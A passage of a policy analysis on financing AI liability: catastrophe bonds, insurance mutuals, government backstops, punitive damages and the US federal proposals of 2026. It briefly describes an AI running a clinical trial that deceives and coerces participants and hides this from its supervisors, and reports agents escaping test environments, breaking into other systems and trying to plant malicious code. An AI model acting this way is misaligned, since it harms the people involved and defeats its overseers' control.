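The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is his main precedent. The NRC says it is the only provider of the $1.06 billion in property insurance that each reactor site must carry. That insurance pays to stabilise and clean up the owner's site, while a separate pool of commercial insurers covers harm to the public. The precedent shows that competitors can insure one another's property and police one another's safety, but not that they will build up enough money to compensate strangers.

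An insurer owned by the whole industry may also be lenient toward it. Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to be independent enough of any one member to act as a check on that member. This independence would help against a single reckless developer, but less so if all the members wanted to release products quickly. Trout warns that an insurer with a monopoly might resist higher standards, because they could make its other customers look negligent. Outside reinsurers with money at stake could press the mutual to be stricter, as could a regulator with power over its standards.

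### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that developers and insurers lack, by buying catastrophe bonds. Unlike a performance bond, a catastrophe bond is an investment that people buy for its high return. Investors put their money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the company that wants protection pays them a yearly fee. If a specified disaster happens before the bond ends, the money goes towards the losses. Otherwise, investors get it back. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

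*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an additional four to six times that amount for taking an unfamiliar risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the money invested each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.5% of the $100 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

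The same formula gives a much lower price for a rarer disaster. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of total loss, the fee would be 0.05% to 0.07%, or $50 million to $70 million a year on $100 billion, which is far cheaper than an $8 billion cash bond. But investors would have to believe the 1-in-10,000 figure. If they feared the true chance was 1 in 100, they would want at least 1% to break even.

A major AI accident would probably drive down technology shares just as investors lost money on the bonds, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market as a whole. Reti and Weil reply that investors could buy the bonds and bet against those shares. This could protect an individual fund, at a price, but it only passes the loss to whoever takes the other side of the bet.

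The terms must also define exactly what counts as a disaster. Victims may wait years if payment depends on a court judgment. Payment could be quick if it depends on a measurable event, such as an agent taking control of more than a stated amount of resources, but the disaster that happens might not trigger payment. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after the event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

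To keep developers careful, they would also vary the fee with an independent safety rating. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can replace inspections and underwriting, because investors know much less about a developer's models than the developer does. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

### Government as insurer of last resort

A government can promise $80 billion without setting it aside, because it can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster. In the $100 billion example, it could cover everything above the developer's $20 billion for an expected $8 million a year. Such a promise avoids nearly all the cost of a cash bond, which is the main economic argument for a public backstop.

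*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover: compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. The United States created a backstop for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices so sharply that, by Trout's account, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues report that a lack of cover also grounded airlines and halted construction projects. They fear that a sudden withdrawal of AI cover after a disaster could do more economic damage than the disaster.

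One objection is that taxpayers would bear the losses while developers kept the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that state support could start a race to the bottom in AI regulation. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already rescue people and important industries after disasters, so developers have a free implicit guarantee. An explicit guarantee would let the government charge developers and impose safety conditions.

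This is convincing only if the government charges enough. If it charged $8 million a year and the true chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000, the fee should have been $80 million, and taxpayers would be giving the developer $72 million a year. Trout and colleagues note that the federal government has earned a modest surplus from Price-Anderson, but it has never had to pay for a large accident, so it would show a surplus even if its fees were much too low. Trout and colleagues also describe the terrorism programme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the companies it protects less careful.

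Better estimates of these losses would help. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers how much they would lose. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would show which insurers had promised more than they could pay, but the probability of a disaster would still be harder to estimate than the damage.

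### Punitive damages in smaller cases

All these schemes collect the largest payments after a catastrophe. Weil proposes collecting some of the money beforehand, from developers whose systems cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary award to cover the catastrophic risk the developer took.

His example is an AI system running a clinical trial. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

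The same method can fill the gap in the $100 billion example. The developer's expected liability falls $8 million a year short of the harm it risks. If there is a 1% chance each year of a smaller, related accident that ends in a successful lawsuit, the punitive award should be

$8 million ÷ 0.01 = $800 million

The developer then expects to pay $8 million a year in punitive damages and $2 million through the catastrophe itself, which together equal the full expected harm. If courts recognise the safeguard and halve the award for a developer that uses it, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million a year and is worth buying for $3 million.

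#### Proving a risk that did not materialise

The award depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If a jury put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the shortfall would be $80 million and the award $8 billion. At 1 in 100,000, the award would be $80 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree that much. The estimates of nuclear core damage differed by a factor of 50, and engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands advanced AI.

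Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody states it. A jury would at least have a failed system to examine, unlike a regulator deciding beforehand. This is a fair point, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year, while a developer that has paid an $8 billion judgment may not get the money back.

Trout raises a related doubt in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Punitive damages would give developers a noisy signal about which risks to reduce, while an accurately priced government guarantee would give a clearer signal and require fewer lawsuits. Pricing the guarantee depends on the same uncertain probability, though the government could adjust the price as evidence came in.

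#### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. A developer that took reasonable care would usually not have to pay them, even if its system was very dangerous. Weil thinks that state courts could change this rule themselves, and that legislatures could do it faster and more clearly.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. The award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the ordinary damages. He points out that some precedents allow high multiples, and that these punitive damages are meant to correct a developer's incentives rather than to express outrage. A statute setting out the calculation in advance might strengthen that argument, but courts have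 not tested it.

#### Whether warning cases occur

The method fails if catastrophes happen without smaller accidents first. In the example, a developer worth $20 billion can pay at most $20 billion in punitive damages. If warning cases occur less than about once every 2,500 years, the necessary award is again more than the developer can pay.

Events in 2026 suggest that at least some warning cases are much more common than that. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes agents that left their test environments, entered other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If four such cases a year led to judgments, an award of only $2 million in each would cover the $8 million shortfall, and awards of that size would be much easier to defend in court.

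But an incident has to become public before anyone can sue over it. GovAI finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report such incidents or that independent experts investigate them. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If victims discovered and proved only half of all warning cases, each award would have to be twice as large to keep total liability the same.

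A developer might also prevent the warning cases without preventing the catastrophe. A filter that stopped agents from making small, visible mistakes could halve the expected punitive damages without reducing the $100 billion risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would give heavy weight to whether the precautions that prevent a particular kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A case in which an agent deceived its supervisors might then bring a large punitive award, while one in which it misread a database might bring none. The rule is sensible, but it gives the jury another uncertain quantity to estimate.

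### When nobody could pay or be paid

Some harms would leave no working court to award damages. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%. No pool of developers, investors or governments could pay compensation after such an event, because nobody would be left to receive it. A disaster that killed fewer people but destroyed banks, courts and governments could also leave survivors with little or no way to collect compensation.

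Punitive damages are the only payment described here that could still cover such a risk, since courts would collect them before the catastrophe. But charging a developer the full expected cost would close it down. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that loss would have an expected cost of $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. And if the first failure killed everyone, there would be no earlier case, so the developer would never pay anything.

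A government that believes a system carries such a risk has to prevent the harm directly, by restricting what the system can reach, requiring tests before anyone runs it, or forbidding developers to build it. Weil, who wants liability to be the main tool of AI policy, accepts that no known set of rules would guarantee safety except a global ban on models above a certain level of capability. Governments would have to decide whether to impose that ban before they had any accident to learn from.

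## Using bonds, insurance and liability together

A ban or safety rule applies before any accident happens, but a government must know enough to write it. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever creates the risk. Most dangerous trades face both. An American petrol station has to meet standards for its tanks and show that it can pay for a leak, and it can be sued if one happens.

### Four tests for choosing

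In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell proposed four tests for deciding how far to rely on lawsuits and how far on rules imposed in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and how much each approach costs to run.

Liability has the advantage when the injurer knows more than the regulator. A deployer knows which systems its agent can reach and what the work is worth, so one rule for all deployers would demand too much of some and too little of others. But a consultant who rents a model may know less about how it fails than a regulator that collects incident reports from thousands of users. Courts can also lack knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only developers have the facts, and it wants strict liability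 for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

Rules set in advance work better than liability when the injurer cannot pay, because they can require care that an operator with few assets would otherwise skip. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill of 2025, deals with inability to pay only after the harm. Under the bill, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This directs the victim to a company that can pay, but it doesn't help if neither the developer nor the deployer can.

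An injurer that may escape suit behaves much like one with too few assets to pay damages. If victims can trace only one accident in four, a strictly liable operator expects to pay $2.5 million for each $10 million accident. Spending $60,000 on monitoring to cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would save it only $25,000 in expected damages. Some harms may also fall outside existing law. Gabriel Weil has warned that an agent could do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

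Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must visit everybody. Inspecting 100,000 small deployers at $2,000 each would cost $200 million a year. If one in 1,000 caused an accident that led to a lawsuit costing $300,000, the legal costs would be $30 million. Inspection can be worthwhile for the largest developers, however. The five developers in the earlier catastrophe example have a combined expected harm of $50 million a year. Inspecting them at $2 million each would cost $10 million, which is worthwhile if it removes more than a fifth of that harm.

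Bonds and mandatory insurance are imposed in advance, but they govern how much money must be available for compensation rather than how the operator must behave. The regulator has to estimate how much harm an agent could do, and the operator still decides how to prevent it. These requirements help when the operator cannot pay, but they do little for a victim who never learns whose agent caused the damage.

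### Why the two can work better together

Suppose half of all deployers run agents that could do $10 million of harm, half run agents that could do $1 million, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Monitoring costs $50,000 a year and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it prevents $100,000 of expected harm from a high-risk agent and $10,000 from a low-risk one.

A regulator relying on rules alone would require every deployer to monitor, because the average benefit of $55,000 exceeds the cost. That would waste $40,000 a year on each low-risk agent. If deployers are also strictly liable, those with high-risk agents and more than $5 million in assets will monitor anyway. The regulator can then require only a cheap precaution that every agent needs, such as a spending limit. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows more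 generally that the best mandatory standard is lower when liability also applies.

Poorer deployers with high-risk agents would still skip the monitoring. Mandatory insurance could change that if insurers charged less for monitored agents.

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine the two. They showed that under negligence, firms may take too little care or too much when they cannot predict how much a court will require.

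Suppose a wealthy operator can spend $60,000 a year on monitoring that cuts the annual chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. It thinks that after an accident, a court would find it negligent 30% of the time without monitoring and 10% of the time with it. Its expected annual cost is $60,000 without monitoring and $70,000 with it, so it does not monitor, although monitoring would save society a net $40,000 a year.

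Now suppose courts always hold an operator liable if it has no monitoring team, hold it liable 80% of the time if it has one, and never hold it liable if it has two. The second team costs another $60,000 but lowers the chance of an accident only from 1% to 0.8%, which prevents $20,000 of expected harm. The operator expects to pay $140,000 for monitoring and damages with one team and $120,000 with two, so it hires the second team even though that team costs $40,000 more than the harm it prevents.

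A rule requiring one team corrects the first mistake before judges agree on a standard. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson find that such a rule should be less strict when combined with liability than when used alone, because liability still gives firms a reason to do more. The rule does not correct the second mistake, because firms can still take too many precautions.

Agents fit these assumptions well. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told US senators that AI could make liability law inconsistent and uncertain, and that courts, which see only the cases before them, may be slow to respond. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for more study of how to combine the available approaches. Several of the problems appear only once a government combines these approaches.

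### Whether liability should stop at the bond

A company is normally liable for harm beyond the amount of its bond. Boyd describes exceptions for ships carrying oil or hazardous cargo and for nuclear plants, where American law caps liability at the amount of cover it requires. A cap makes losses more predictable, which can lower the price of cover and attract more insurers. It can also reduce an industry's opposition to the requirement. But those responsible do not pay for damage above the cap.

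For ordinary deployers, the drawback seems larger. A strictly liable operator with $8 million in assets would spend $60,000 a year on monitoring if that reduced its expected damages by $80,000. If the law required a $2 million bond and capped liability at that amount, monitoring would save the operator only $20,000, and it would stop. An operator with $2 million in assets would lose the same amount with or without the cap, so the cap weakens incentives only for companies that could pay more than the cap. Insurers need the cap less, because their policies already limit what they must pay.

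Under the shipping rules, an owner loses the protection of the cap if it fails to report the incident promptly. This is in addition to the exceptions for gross negligence and safety violations that applied to BP's well. If legislators capped liability for agents, perhaps in return for contributions to an industry pool, a similar reporting condition would make it expensive to conceal an accident.

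### Who gets the money first

Bankruptcy law generally stops creditors from collecting on their own, and Boyd notes that environmental claims have no special priority over other debts. Most people harmed by an agent would face the same problem. Suppose a bankrupt deployer has $2 million and owes $1.5 million to a bank with security over its assets. Victims with $2 million of claims would share only the remaining $500,000. If the deployer had put $1 million into a bond pledged to victims before it borrowed, they would get at least $1 million.

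A law could instead rank victims ahead of the bank. This would tie up no capital, and the bank would have a reason to check what the agent could do before lending. But the bank would charge more for loans, even to careful deployers, and victims would still get nothing from a company that had already spent its money. A bond protects a definite sum, so it better suits deployers that start with little money.

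Regulators can sometimes demand a bond after a company has filed for bankruptcy. Industrial Salvage, a landfill operator, wanted to cancel its duty to provide financial assurance along with its debts, but in 1996 a court treated the duty as a regulatory obligation that bankruptcy did not erase. Such a ruling does little good if the company has no money, as Wyoming found with its coal mines. In another case that Boyd describes, the federal government won an order for $3.5 million of assurance against Power Engineering, a Colorado metal refinisher that had been disposing of assets and threatening bankruptcy. The federal government had to act because the state had not required the assurance.

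A bond for agents also needs rules for dividing the money among victims. Suppose a $1 million bond covers both failed jobs and harm to outsiders. Customers notice the failed jobs first and collect $900,000. An outsider then discovers $500,000 of damage and can collect only $100,000. Separate bonds, or a share reserved for outsiders, would prevent customers' claims from using up the money available to outsiders.

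### Whether following the rules is a defence

Shavell argued in 1984 that following a safety rule should not automatically excuse an injurer. Regulators write rules with imperfect knowledge, and some firms ought to do more than the minimum. In the example with high- and low-risk agents, every deployer had to install a spending limit. If installing one were a full defence, wealthy deployers with high-risk agents would stop monitoring them, each saving $50,000 a year but adding $100,000 to the expected harm.

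He also argued that breaking a rule should not always prove negligence, since some required precautions cost an unusually safe firm more than they are worth. A regulator could still fine the firm for breaking the rule.

The case for giving compliance some weight is stronger. In Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's model, firms may take wasteful precautions because they cannot predict what will satisfy a court. They would face less uncertainty if judges treated compliance with a detailed, recent rule as strong evidence of care. The claimant could still win by showing that the deployer knew of a danger the rule did not address. This approach would be less helpful for agents if the rule was two years old and covered models with very different abilities.

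### Insurance and direct regulation

Boyd sees third-party scrutiny as one of the main benefits of financial assurance, because insurers and sureties watch their customers for their own commercial reasons. Whether they pay for inspections depends on how much they could lose. Suppose a $20,000 inspection would lead a deployer to halve its 2% chance of a $10 million accident. The inspection would save an insurer $100,000 in expected claims on a $10 million policy but only $10,000 on a $1 million policy, so the insurer would pay for it only under the larger policy.

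For the same reason, an insurer has little reason to look for catastrophes that would cost far more than its policy limit. Mandatory cover could weaken direct regulation if legislators treated an insurance certificate as proof that an agent was safe. But a levy on premiums could also help pay for regulation. If 10,000 deployers each paid an annual premium of $100,000, a 2% levy would raise $20 million a year for government inspectors.

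Trout adds that insurers sometimes fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, since both can reduce claims. He concludes that regulation by insurance works best when the law makes one company liable regardless of fault, or makes it the only company liable. An insurer has more reason to prevent a loss when it expects to bear all of it than when it hopes another insurer's customer will be held liable.

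The government still has to check that the cover exists. A 2001 study by the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency found that 19% of the hazardous waste facilities it examined did not meet their financial assurance requirements. The manufacturer Ekco Housewares submitted an insurance policy as proof of cover although it knew the exclusions made the policy unacceptable, and it backdated the document. An appeals court reduced the company's $4.6 million penalty only slightly. A deployer could present a general liability policy that excludes AI, so a mandate would need to specify the policy's wording as well as the amount of cover.

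### Matching the instruments to the harm

| Kind of harm | Money in advance | Liability and safety rules | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed paid tasks | Fee in escrow, with a surety bond if a replacement would cost more than the fee | Contract law | The customer can check the work and get a quote for redoing it. Customers can refuse to hire a provider without a bond, so a general mandate adds little. |
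| Frequent small harms to strangers | Mandatory insurance with a modest limit and a quick claims process | Strict liability for the deployer | Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit, and many deployers have few assets. Frequent claims help insurers identify careful customers, and strict liability discourages running agents for work of little value. |
| Large harms within a firm's means | Proof of assets, but no cash bond | Liability without a cap, strict where courts cannot easily see precautions | The firm has enough to lose and usually knows the risk best. A bond would tie up capital without making it much more careful. |
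| Catastrophes | Insurance up to what the market can bear, then an industry pool and a government backstop | Safety rules, inspections and a power to stop the system, with liability for everything the firm owns | No firm can pay, so liability deters too little. The pool can compensate survivors, but safety rules have to do most of the prevention. |

The same accident can belong in different rows depending on the company. A large bank could pay for a $10 million loss that would bankrupt the consultant with $50,000. The consultant would need insurance for nearly the whole amount, so the premium is a useful test of whether the work is worth the risk.

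The recommendation for small harms depends on victims being able to identify the deployer. Until they can do so regularly, strict liability and insurance would leave many of them unpaid. Until then, requiring deployers to keep logs and label their agents' activity may be more valuable than raising policy limits.

### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

Press accounts of the main federal proposals in autumn 2026 mention no requirement to post a bond or buy insurance. The proposals mostly concern precautions before an accident or lawsuits after one.

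The Senate talks dealt mainly with precautions. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators had discussed imposing a duty to design AI products to prevent "catastrophic risks" and letting the government block some models. Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

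This would address the catastrophe row of the table, but much would depend on the meaning of "reasonable", which remained unclear. The Commerce Department could reduce the uncertainty that Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson described by publishing detailed standards, but if it left the word undefined, companies would still have to guess what it meant. Negotiators were also considering barring states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If that included damages claims under state law, victims could lose a remedy without gaining a federal fund.

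The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a House discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October (Targeted News Service), takes almost the opposite approach. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

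Under the draft, courts would no longer have to judge a developer's precautions, but somebody would still have to establish what caused the harm and how much it cost. The approach works well when a rich developer causes large harms. It offers less to the victims of a start-up that has already spent its investors' money, unless the law also requires the start-up to show that it can pay.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking by agents. It would create civil and criminal liability for both operators and developers, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Stanciuc says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Courts would have to decide which limits are reasonable, but this standard could remove one obstacle in existing law, because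 the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent. Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Anthropic's proposal focuses on stopping a model before it causes a disaster. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, describes a draft that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

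Independent evaluators registered with the department would examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, but the fee could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The judge would then decide whether to suspend the model.

These thresholds measure the size of the harm but not the developer's ability to pay for it. A developer worth $50 million could run an agent capable of doing $900 million of damage without reaching the financial threshold. If the agent did that much damage, victims could recover at most about 6% of their losses from the company. A duty to show financial assurance would be most useful in this range, where the expected damage is below the threshold for suspension but more than the company could pay.

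The draft would also override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Insurers need that information to price risks, and courts need it to trace accidents, so replacing those requirements with weaker federal ones could make liability less effective even if people could still sue.

None of these proposals had become law by 10 November 2026. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability for after they take control in January, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate bill still looked like the most likely route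 to action in 2026, despite renewed disagreements.

A new majority would not settle the matter, because President Trump could still refuse to sign a bill. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as an indication that he would not sign new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", so the White House might resist a bill limited to liability less than one that also required safety tests or money in advance.
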